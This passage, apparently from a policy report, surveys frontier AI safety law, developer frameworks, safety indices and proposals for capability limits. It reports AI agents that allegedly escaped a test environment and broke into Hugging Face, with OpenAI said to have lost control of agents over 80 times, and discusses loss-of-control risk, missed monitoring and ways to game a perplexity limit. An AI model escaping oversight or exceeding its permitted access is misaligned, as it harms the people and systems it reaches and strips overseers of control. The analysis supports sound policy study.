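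The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer. According to a fact sheet by the technology vendor Carahsoft, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and send them to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the law also sets rules on what auditors can see and how long companies must keep the results.

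These rules are stronger than those for Anthropic's voluntary annual check on procedure, but have a similar limit. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the Illinois audit as a test of whether the developer complies with the law's framework requirements. An auditor could catch a company that skipped a promised test, but would be less able to fault one that promised an inadequate test and carried it out.

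The audit may still push companies to write more specific commitments, because a promise to act "as appropriate" is hard to audit and a published report that repeatedly noted this would be embarrassing. An auditor who wanted to keep the client might instead accept the vague wording and certify that the company had followed it. The Illinois law requires the auditor to have no financial interest in the company, but that doesn't remove this incentive, because the developer hires the auditor.

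Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests that developers combine their compliance programmes for the three states before the Illinois law takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine sees the three states' laws as a de facto national standard because they are so similar and developers release the same models nationwide. Congress could still replace them with a federal law.

### How the European Union's rules differ

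The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A provider can show that it complies by signing a code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that it complies.

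The code's rules on external evaluators are more specific than anything in the state laws. Signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. A company is also exempt if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and can't find anyone suitable, but it must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

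Without the second exception, a shortage of evaluators could block a release indefinitely. But the company judges who is suitable, and if it asks for rare skills and offers little access, it may get no qualified applicants. The code also lets the company decide whether to proceed after an unfavourable evaluation, although the AI Office can ask how it reached that decision.

Companies still define their own risk tiers under the code, as they do in the United States, but regulators can challenge the substance of what they write. Under Article 92 of the Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 93 lets it ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that doesn't comply faces a fine. Of these laws, the Act comes closest to giving an outside body the power to stop a release,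 though the Commission has to intervene to do so, as companies don't need a licence before releasing a model.

| Law | Does it set a safety standard? | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No, it holds the company to its own framework | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, it requires frameworks and disclosure | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
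| Illinois, SB 315 | No, but it adds an independent audit from 2028 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| European Union, AI Act and code | In part: the Act requires mitigation, and the company defines its own tiers | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for most of the state duties, a $1 million penalty would equal about 18 hours' revenue and a $3 million penalty a little over two days'. The largest European fine would cost any company at least 11 days' revenue. If Heron would bring in $3 million a day, a three-week delay to repair its classifier would cost $63 million in sales. A single $1 million penalty would do little to discourage an early release, unless the attorney general could prove many separate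 violations or the company feared the publicity.

### Two documents for the same risks

California can penalise a developer for breaking "its own frontier AI framework", so it matters which document counts as that framework. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also the public summary of the framework it prepares under the European code. It describes the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements".

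The compliance document is in one way broader than the Preparedness Framework, because it covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, far below what the framework counts as severe harm. Its upper tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons largely repeat the framework's definitions of High and Critical. OpenAI also states that it won't deploy a model with unacceptable residual risk unless it adds measures that sufficiently minimise the risk.

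But that rule is about deployment. The explicit promise to halt development at Critical is in the voluntary text, as are the conditions for relaxing safeguards in response to a rival's release. The compliance document covers internal models only "in some cases", when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. An experimental model that escapes during a test might qualify, but the company's lawyer could argue otherwise.

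Anthropic made the same division in December 2025, when it published its *Frontier Compliance Framework* for California's law and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, for which the voluntary policy has no threshold. The voluntary policy contains all of Anthropic's commitments on external review, the Trust's approval of reviewers, and delaying development when the company has a clear lead.

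Keeping the voluntary text separate from the enforceable one makes it easier for developers to make ambitious promises and try out ideas such as Anthropic's external reviews. If every ambitious promise could lead to a penalty, a company's lawyers would advise it to make fewer of them. The drawback is that companies get public credit for the voluntary text. OpenAI cited its Preparedness Framework as progress on the commitments it made in Seoul, and few people who heard about it would have known which parts a state could enforce.

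The voluntary text is still subject to legal limits. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. General consumer protection law also applies to misleading claims, and California has used it in its first major case over a frontier developer's safeguards.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, had some influence over OpenAI's safety arrangements before the Hugging Face breach. He cleared the company's restructuring in October 2025 after negotiating concessions to ensure safety would be a priority, as his office reported in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, describes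 a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. OpenAI can rewrite its framework on its own but would presumably need Bonta's consent to change that agreement.

After the breach, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Bonta opened his own investigation and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026.

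In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI:

- deliberately removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, then tested them in an environment they could escape from
- missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped
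- learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later
- misled the public by claiming that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight
- obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages

Bonta also states that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, the Hugging Face attack was the most serious of many failures, and OpenAI would find it harder to defend as an isolated accident. The complaint doesn't show how serious the other cases were, which Bonta blames on OpenAI's refusal to provide details.

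The suit has two legal bases. The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including misleading the public. The second is public nuisance, a doctrine that lets officials seek a court order against something that endangers the community at large. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes, but in 2021 a trial judge in Orange County rejected a nuisance case against opioid manufacturers. Software that breaks into computers during a company's own tests is a new kind of nuisance case, and OpenAI will probably argue that the doctrine doesn't cover it.

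The complaint's first page names two laws, and SB 53 is not one of them. But the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff treat a breach of another law as an unlawful practice, so the state could in principle allege a breach of SB 53 that way.

The voluntary framework does play a part, because Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, reports that the alleged failures include not doing the continuous monitoring called for in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had already acknowledged in August that it hadn't monitored every training run in which models used tools. It could still argue that the framework didn't require this, since the safeguards for High cyber capability apply to large-scale internal deployment,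 and a test may not count as deployment. Even then, the state may be able to win on deception without proving a breach of the framework, by showing that OpenAI's public assurances misled people about how it tested its models.

Headwaters Wire reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and that the agents carried out about 17,600 attacker actions. If the court counted every action as a violation, each defendant would owe about $44 million, but it could count far fewer. The other remedies may matter more. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026, Associated Press) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Unlike a fixed fine, the amount given up would grow with the company's gains. A court order could also require particular safeguards,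 which OpenAI couldn't then remove by revising a policy.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed similar intrusions by their models, which supports OpenAI's objection to being singled out but doesn't show that its own monitoring was adequate.

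The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported on 23 November that Attorney General Bonta had defended his suit against OpenAI in his weekly newsletter, writing that the company had put "growth and speed ahead of safety". No ruling had been reported by early December. The claims are still allegations, and a trial could be years away.

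The suit also concerns testing and training, not a release. If it succeeds, it will show that a state can hold a developer responsible for harm its models cause before anyone outside the company uses them. It would be less informative about a case in which a company released a model that caused no harm and the only complaint was that its safeguards had been too weak.

### Who else can sue

Illinois and New York expressly bar private suits under their AI laws. Wilson Sonsini points out that California's law lets only the attorney general seek penalties but has no comparable bar, which leaves private plaintiffs some room to try suing.

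Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued in the same month as Bonta. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask for court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which bought xAI earlier in the year. They argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and no realistic plan to prevent further harm. Their case is much broader than California's because it challenges the development of frontier AI across most of the industry. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice they object to.

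Much of the nonprofits' opening argument consists of warnings from the companies and their leaders. They quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly", and cite Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It's reasonable to ask why a company that believes this is still building the technology. But if courts treat candid warnings as admissions, executives will have a reason to stop giving them, which would deprive the public of one of its better sources of information about the risks.

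A company that sells shares to the public also answers to its investors. Anthropic used a securities filing to announce that it had met its automated research threshold, and US law lets investors sue over material misstatements in such filings. Executives may therefore check a filing more carefully than a voluntary policy. However, the law compensates shareholders for losses caused by misleading filings, so people harmed by a model would receive nothing under it if the company had disclosed the risk accurately.

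### Reputation and independent scores

If no law applies, critics can still put pressure on a developer by publicising its broken promise. Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or their relations with regulators. For this to work, outsiders need a way to compare companies without reading every policy themselves.

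Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score for each of the 780 pairs of framework and criterion, with supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement, so a company that disagrees can see which judgement to dispute.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found at any of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. Young companies may not be able to match the nuclear industry yet, but 54% is a realistic target because each of these practices already appeared in some competitor's policy.

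Governance had the widest gap between the median (20%) and the best practice (75%). The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. These shortfalls are harder to excuse than weak estimates of biological risk, because banks and airlines have had risk officers and auditors for decades, and an AI company could adopt both without scientific progress.

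The researchers also found that phrases such as "may consider" made it hard to predict what companies would do or to check later whether they had kept their word. Several companies measured their risks relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. The researchers concluded that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies accountable.

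The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader in scope. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, including written policies, incidents, test results and the treatment of whistleblowers. It also surveyed the companies, and five responded. Seven experts then graded each company in six domains, and the institute averaged their grades. The index doesn't include Microsoft or Amazon.

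| Developer | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C− |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ |
| xAI | F | D | F |

The institute recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. It couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. It noted that Meta, xAI and others had recently published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. But it found that some of the industry's frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision makers.

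Both projects involve a good deal of judgement. The institute's experts chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far they disagreed. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, which a company could decline to sign for reasons unrelated to its safeguards. The two sets of results also overlap, because the index grades frameworks under the same four headings that Stelling and colleagues used.

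A more basic objection is that scoring a policy's text doesn't measure the company's conduct. A company at the median could triple its score by copying its competitors' best paragraphs, without running any extra tests. A score can also understate what a company does. Anthropic gave METR eleven weeks of access that its policy didn't require, which wouldn't count toward a score based on the policy. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect practice, and that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were.

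Such scores are still useful, because a court or an auditor will compare the company's behaviour with the text, and a promise too vague to score well will probably be too vague to enforce. But a good score shows only that a company has made commitments specific enough for others to check.

The index comes closer to measuring conduct. For example, its reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement. The index also gives some idea of how severe the reputational penalty is. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause, calling this a "moving goalpost". But Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+ and Meta's rose from D to D+, since pledges to pause were only one of many things the reviewers considered.

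Even an index that rates companies' conduct can cover only what outsiders know. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its broad range of tests, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The following month, OpenAI's agents escaped from one of those tests and broke into Hugging Face.

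## What do developers ask governments to require of everyone?

Anthropic and OpenAI both want governments to set binding rules on severe risks for the whole industry. Anthropic asks for a public agency that could stop a company from releasing a model or even training it. Its own policy doesn't give any outsider that power. OpenAI wants mandatory testing and shared limits on how capable models become, but hasn't said who would enforce the limits. The other large developers have proposed much less.

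Anthropic's requests changed during 2026, so the table separates its Advanced AI Framework, a draft bill that Politico published on 16 October, and a 30 November essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI proposed its capability limits also on 30 November.

| Part | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October | Amodei's essay, November | OpenAI's limits, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
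| Trigger for a block | A missing or poor evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent catastrophic risk | A capability threshold reached without matching safeguards | An agreed limit on ability relative to people |
| Required safeguard or argument | Regular risk reports and outside reviews | Periodic outside evaluations | Safety and security that match the model's capability | Evidence that safeguards work before each step up |
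| Assessor | Independent evaluator | Evaluator registered with the Commerce Department | Agency or licensed third party, plus evaluators inside the company | Not named |
| Decision maker | Government agency, perhaps through a court | Court, at the government's request | Government agency | Not named |
| Delay | Until the developer corrects the violation | No fixed wait reported | 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | No fixed wait |
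| Sanction | Fines, bans on further releases, limits on existing models | Block on release or use | Block on release or training | None |
| State law | Narrow override, only if the federal law is strong | Overrides some state laws | States may go further in most areas | No override proposed |

### Anthropic's plan for a federal agency

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that every developer make a strong argument for its safeguards, but no regulator enforces this. The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), published on 10 June 2026, describes how a government could check developers' claims and act on them. In an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow.

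The framework would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold is the same as in the European Union's AI Act and a tenth of California's. Anthropic's own policy uses capability thresholds instead, and the company accepts that the law may also need a capability threshold if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

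Under Anthropic's proposal, the law would require covered companies to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The law would therefore address cyberattacks, for which Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold. Companies would also publish a risk report at least every six months. Outsiders should be able to follow most of the report's reasoning and reach roughly the same conclusion as they would with all of the company's information.

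Each company would have to start regularly engaging an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, have access to the company's most capable models, and publish a review. Anthropic promises less in its own review process, which is required only in narrow circumstances and doesn't guarantee access to models.

Anthropic also anticipates "evaluator shopping", in which companies hire the least demanding evaluators. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high. A common fund could pay them, so none would depend on a particular developer.

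Under one of the enforcement options Anthropic proposes, an agency could act if a company hadn't completed the required reports or evaluations, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if either the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then fine the company or ban it from releasing further covered models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict models already in use.

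To prevent overreach, legislators could require the agency to go to court, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. The second restriction would give the evaluators a lot of influence. If they and the company both missed a danger that the agency noticed, the agency could do nothing unless it found a fault in the process.

The framework also places the burden of proof differently from Anthropic's industry recommendation. The recommendation requires the developer to argue convincingly that its safeguards are adequate, while under the framework someone has to find that the risk is significant. If an evaluator with full access to Heron, the invented model from earlier examples, couldn't decide whether its biology classifier was strong enough, the developer would fail the recommendation's test but might still satisfy the law.

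The evaluator might not examine Heron until after its release, because the framework requires regular reviews of risk reports rather than approval of each model. The framework would let the government penalise a dangerous release and block the company's next one, but it would not create a general licensing system.

### The draft bill and the word "imminent"

Anthropic later turned some of these ideas into a draft bill and shared it with a few congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could stop the release or use of a model only where there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that it would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

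Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess companies and their models. The companies could pay them if the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that evaluators wouldn't need a licence and that the government would have to prove its case in court.

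An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework. The bill is partly consistent with that framework, which mentions going to court and starting with a lighter approach. But in June, Anthropic had mentioned imminent risk only as a reason to let the agency act before a court ruled, or to speed up the lawsuit. The bill requires imminent risk before a model can be blocked at all.

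If Heron had a 1% chance each year of helping someone kill 50,000 people, the expected toll would be 500 deaths a year, ten times the number in the bill. But a court might not consider a 1% chance imminent. The bill's list of dangers, as Politico reported it, also leaves out automated research. Twenty-five days after Politico's report, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for that danger.

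Safety advocates reacted angrily. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. He argued that passing the draft could forestall stronger regulation later and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Stopping a release could become harder if courts treated the grounds the law lists for blocking a model as the only ones, or if the law overrode state laws that would otherwise apply.

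Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft translated the June ideas into legislative language and didn't include everything the company wanted. Some ideas, including those in Amodei's September essay on slowing down, were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law. The company also told Stanciuc's publication that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

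Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a company doesn't put everything it wants in a draft bill. But he worried that legislators would treat this one as the starting point for negotiations, and concluded that Anthropic must be roughly content with a weak compromise. Cimino's reply explains why the bill omitted the September ideas. It is less convincing on imminence, because the June framework had already included a broader ground for action.

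### Amodei's essays

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that work to prevent harm could keep up. He proposed putting evaluators inside companies, having democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and seeking cooperation with China on safety while keeping controls on chip exports. His November essay turned the domestic part of this plan into an early outline for legislation.

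According to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), that outline would require companies to assess the risks of each frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block an internal training run as well as a release, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

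Amodei also wants the law to require that evaluators work inside the companies with the access of an employee, as bank examiners do. They could check whether a monitor described in a risk report had actually been switched on, much as a bank examiner looks beyond the annual accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun voluntary versions of this with narrower access.

Amodei now prefers to control the pace of development with capability thresholds. A qualified agency would hold back a model that crossed a threshold without adequate safety and security, so a company could move faster by improving its safeguards. He had earlier considered limiting the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities, which would slow careful and careless companies equally.

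Parekh thinks the powers to block training and enforce capability thresholds would together come close to requiring a licence to train. An agency could stop a model before anyone proposed to release it, even without an imminent risk. This is the largest difference from the October bill, under which the government would have had to prove such a risk in court.

The two texts also treat evaluators and state laws differently. The bill would only require evaluators to register, while the essay proposes licensed testers and a permanent presence inside the company. The bill would override some state laws, but Amodei now wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. He also insists that compliance shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits if it fails to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with him on both state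 laws and liability.

However, the essay is an outline rather than a legal draft like the bill, so it leaves more to work out. Amodei's capability thresholds would need definitions, and the agency would need staff who could judge whether a company's safeguards matched a model's abilities.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei proposes requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model speeds up work on its successor until people can no longer keep up.

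The effect would depend on how long the rest of the work takes. Suppose a company needs 60 days to build each model with the help of the last one, and every model is enough of an advance for the rule to apply:

| Wait before using the new model | Length of each cycle | Cycles in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 6.1 |
| 14 days | 74 days | 4.9 |
| 60 days | 120 days | 3.0 |
| 90 days | 150 days | 2.4 |

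The 14-day row shows the wait Anthropic is trying voluntarily. In this example, it would cut the number of cycles by about a fifth, while the proposed legal wait would cut it by half or more. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites Reuters' observation that the voluntary period is far shorter than the one Amodei wants in law.

A wait gives testers time to find problems, but it doesn't require anyone to conclude that the model is safe. A company could try to avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements, none of which counted as a "much stronger" model. To prevent this, the law would have to measure the total improvement since the last wait, not just the difference between one model and the next.

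### OpenAI's blueprint for a national framework

OpenAI published its main proposal eight days before Anthropic's framework. In OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company warned that AI was raising concerns about cyberattacks, biological misuse and alignment, and that there were early signs of AI development accelerating itself. Its strategy had three parts, which it summarised in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026):

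- a national framework based on what state laws on frontier safety already have in common
- a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the main federal body for frontier AI safety
- a plan across government to make the country more resilient to the harms AI could cause

In a later statement, OpenAI asked for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", with common requirements for testing and independent assessment. It also wants governments to set shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop. OpenAI thinks developers should slow down if they can't otherwise meet certain bars.

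These requests go beyond OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the company sets its own standard and judges whether its safeguards meet it, as it did with Astra. A government standard would at least let critics compare those safeguards with requirements OpenAI hadn't written.

The blueprint gives less detail about how this would work. In a critique, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that OpenAI had specified the override of state laws far more fully than the thresholds, the measurement methods, or the institutions that would assess models. Policymakers would have to build much of what the system needed.

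An override of state laws can take effect as soon as the federal law does, while a new assessor may need years to hire staff and develop tests. If Congress overrode state laws before CAISI was ready to run its tests, developers could face weaker rules in the meantime than they do now. Legislators could avoid this by delaying the override until the federal tests were in operation.

The security duties in the second part of OpenAI's *Democratic governance* papers would also apply to firms that host or serve models. This would cover companies that never train a frontier model but could still leak or misuse one.

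### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a different kind of rule. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and that developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before each increase.

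Most safety frameworks would let a model proceed at any level of ability if its safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman think that beyond some level, no safeguards would be. "Even if we succeed in building perfectly aligned AI", they write, it might be too far beyond people's understanding for people to control. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their pledge that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

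The limits on general ability wouldn't replace thresholds for particular dangers. Heron might be no better than an average graduate at most things, and so stay below the limits, but still be good enough at biology to help a novice make a weapon.

Parekh notes that OpenAI's proposal does not specify a government role, a waiting period or a means of enforcement. OpenAI could add these through the mandatory national rules it has asked for elsewhere. Until it does, the limits depend on companies agreeing to them, and a company that expected to gain from exceeding a limit would have a reason to refuse.

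### How perplexity would work as a yardstick

Any such agreement needs a measure of ability that rival companies accept. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as a shared measure a week before the proposal. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the limits Pachocki proposed could be based partly on perplexity.

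To calculate perplexity, a tester shows the model a text one token (word or part-word) at a time and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*, the perplexity is (*p₁* × *p₂* × … × *pₙ*)^(−1/*n*). Here are two invented models reading a four-word text in which each word is one token:

| Next word | Probability from Model A | Probability from Model B |
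|---|---|---|
| The | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| cat | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| sat | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| down | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Product | 1/256 | 1/16 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 2 |

An agreement might forbid companies to go below a perplexity of 3 on a chosen collection of texts until they had shown that certain safeguards worked. A perplexity of 3 means that a model is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among three equally likely words. Under this agreement, the developer of Model A, which has a perplexity of 4, could proceed, but the developer of Model B, which has a perplexity of 2, would have to wait.

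Perplexity has advantages as a trigger. It takes little compute to measure, and companies can often predict it before a large training run because it improves fairly smoothly as they train larger models on more data. It also doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about whether a model gives "significant" help to an attacker.

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

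In the example, Model B's developer could game the limit by halving the probability that the model gives to each correct word and spreading the difference thinly over thousands of wrong ones. The perplexity would double to 4, which is within the limit, but the correct word could still be the model's first choice every time. The model would then be just as useful to someone who only reads its answers.

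Even honest companies could get different results. If Model A's developer split the same text into eight tokens instead of four, and the model still gave the whole text a probability of 1/256, its perplexity would fall from 4 to 2. Testers can correct for this by averaging per character, but they also need texts that none of the models has seen in training.

The problem Kaplan raises about reinforcement learning is harder to fix. Companies use it to improve models at tasks such as coding and hacking, and it can do this without making them better at predicting ordinary text. If the law limited only perplexity, a company could stop just short of the limit and put its remaining effort into reinforcement learning. OpenAI's agents were being tested on hacking, not text prediction, when they broke into Hugging Face.

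Perplexity is also a poor measure of how far a model's abilities exceed people's, which is what OpenAI wants to limit. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small language models predicted the next token better than humans did, though the models were far less capable than people at most work. A regulator would therefore have to connect perplexity with other tests before using it to judge how far a model exceeded people. Pachocki's "partly" allows for this. A combined measure would address some of Kaplan's objections, but it would also bring back the disputes about judgement that a single number was meant to avoid.

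### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

None of the other large developers appears to have published a proposal in 2026 as detailed as Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

In March 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for an AI action plan, Google favoured a national framework for frontier models that would focus on security and override state laws. It opposed disclosure rules it considered too broad, and it didn't ask for a government veto over releases. Google DeepMind's framework from the previous month recommended minimum levels of security for the whole field, but these concerned the theft of weights rather than misuse by customers. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

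Microsoft asked for more in 2023, when *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* supported licences for the most capable models, with advance notice of large training runs, outside testing before release and checkpoints along the way. Licensing would have given the government a veto, whereas Microsoft's own framework leaves the decision to the company's executives.

Microsoft's more recent draft, the Humanist AI Code of Conduct of September 2026, covers the company's own models and doesn't propose legislation. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from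 2027. The code describes good behaviour more than it sets a condition for releasing a model, so a company could follow it and still need a separate rule for deciding whether a model was safe to release.

Meta appears to have made no comparable proposal for federal safety rules. It has mostly opposed new rules. It declined to sign the European code and, in 2025, set up political groups to support state candidates who favoured lighter AI regulation.

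xAI also appears to have made none. Its founder, Elon Musk, supported California's SB 1047 in 2024, which would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor vetoed that bill. Musk also responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, but an owner's endorsement tells legislators little about which rules the company would accept.

### What developers ask for and what they already allow

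| Developer | Has it asked governments for an outside veto? | Does its own framework give an outsider one? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, over release and training | No |
| OpenAI | It asks governments to set bars for slowing or stopping, without naming who would order a stop | No |
| Google | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes, through licences, in 2023 | No |
| Meta | No comparable proposal | No |
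| xAI | No comparable proposal | No |

Amazon also appears to have no comparable proposal, and its framework gives outsiders no veto.

A company can't give a government agency legal powers by changing its own policy, so some of the gap is unavoidable. But Anthropic could promise not to release a model until a named evaluator had approved it, or give its reviewers the access to models that it wants the law to guarantee. It could also wait 60 days instead of 14 before using a new model in research. These measures would put Anthropic at a greater disadvantage if its rivals didn't take them too, but they wouldn't need an act of Congress.

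OpenAI could make similar promises. It has asked for shared standards for development, and it could publish its own and let an outside body decide whether it had met them. Its embedded assessors can already take concerns to the board committee that can delay a release, so giving one assessor a temporary veto would require a fairly small change to the procedure but have a large practical effect.

### The charge of regulatory capture

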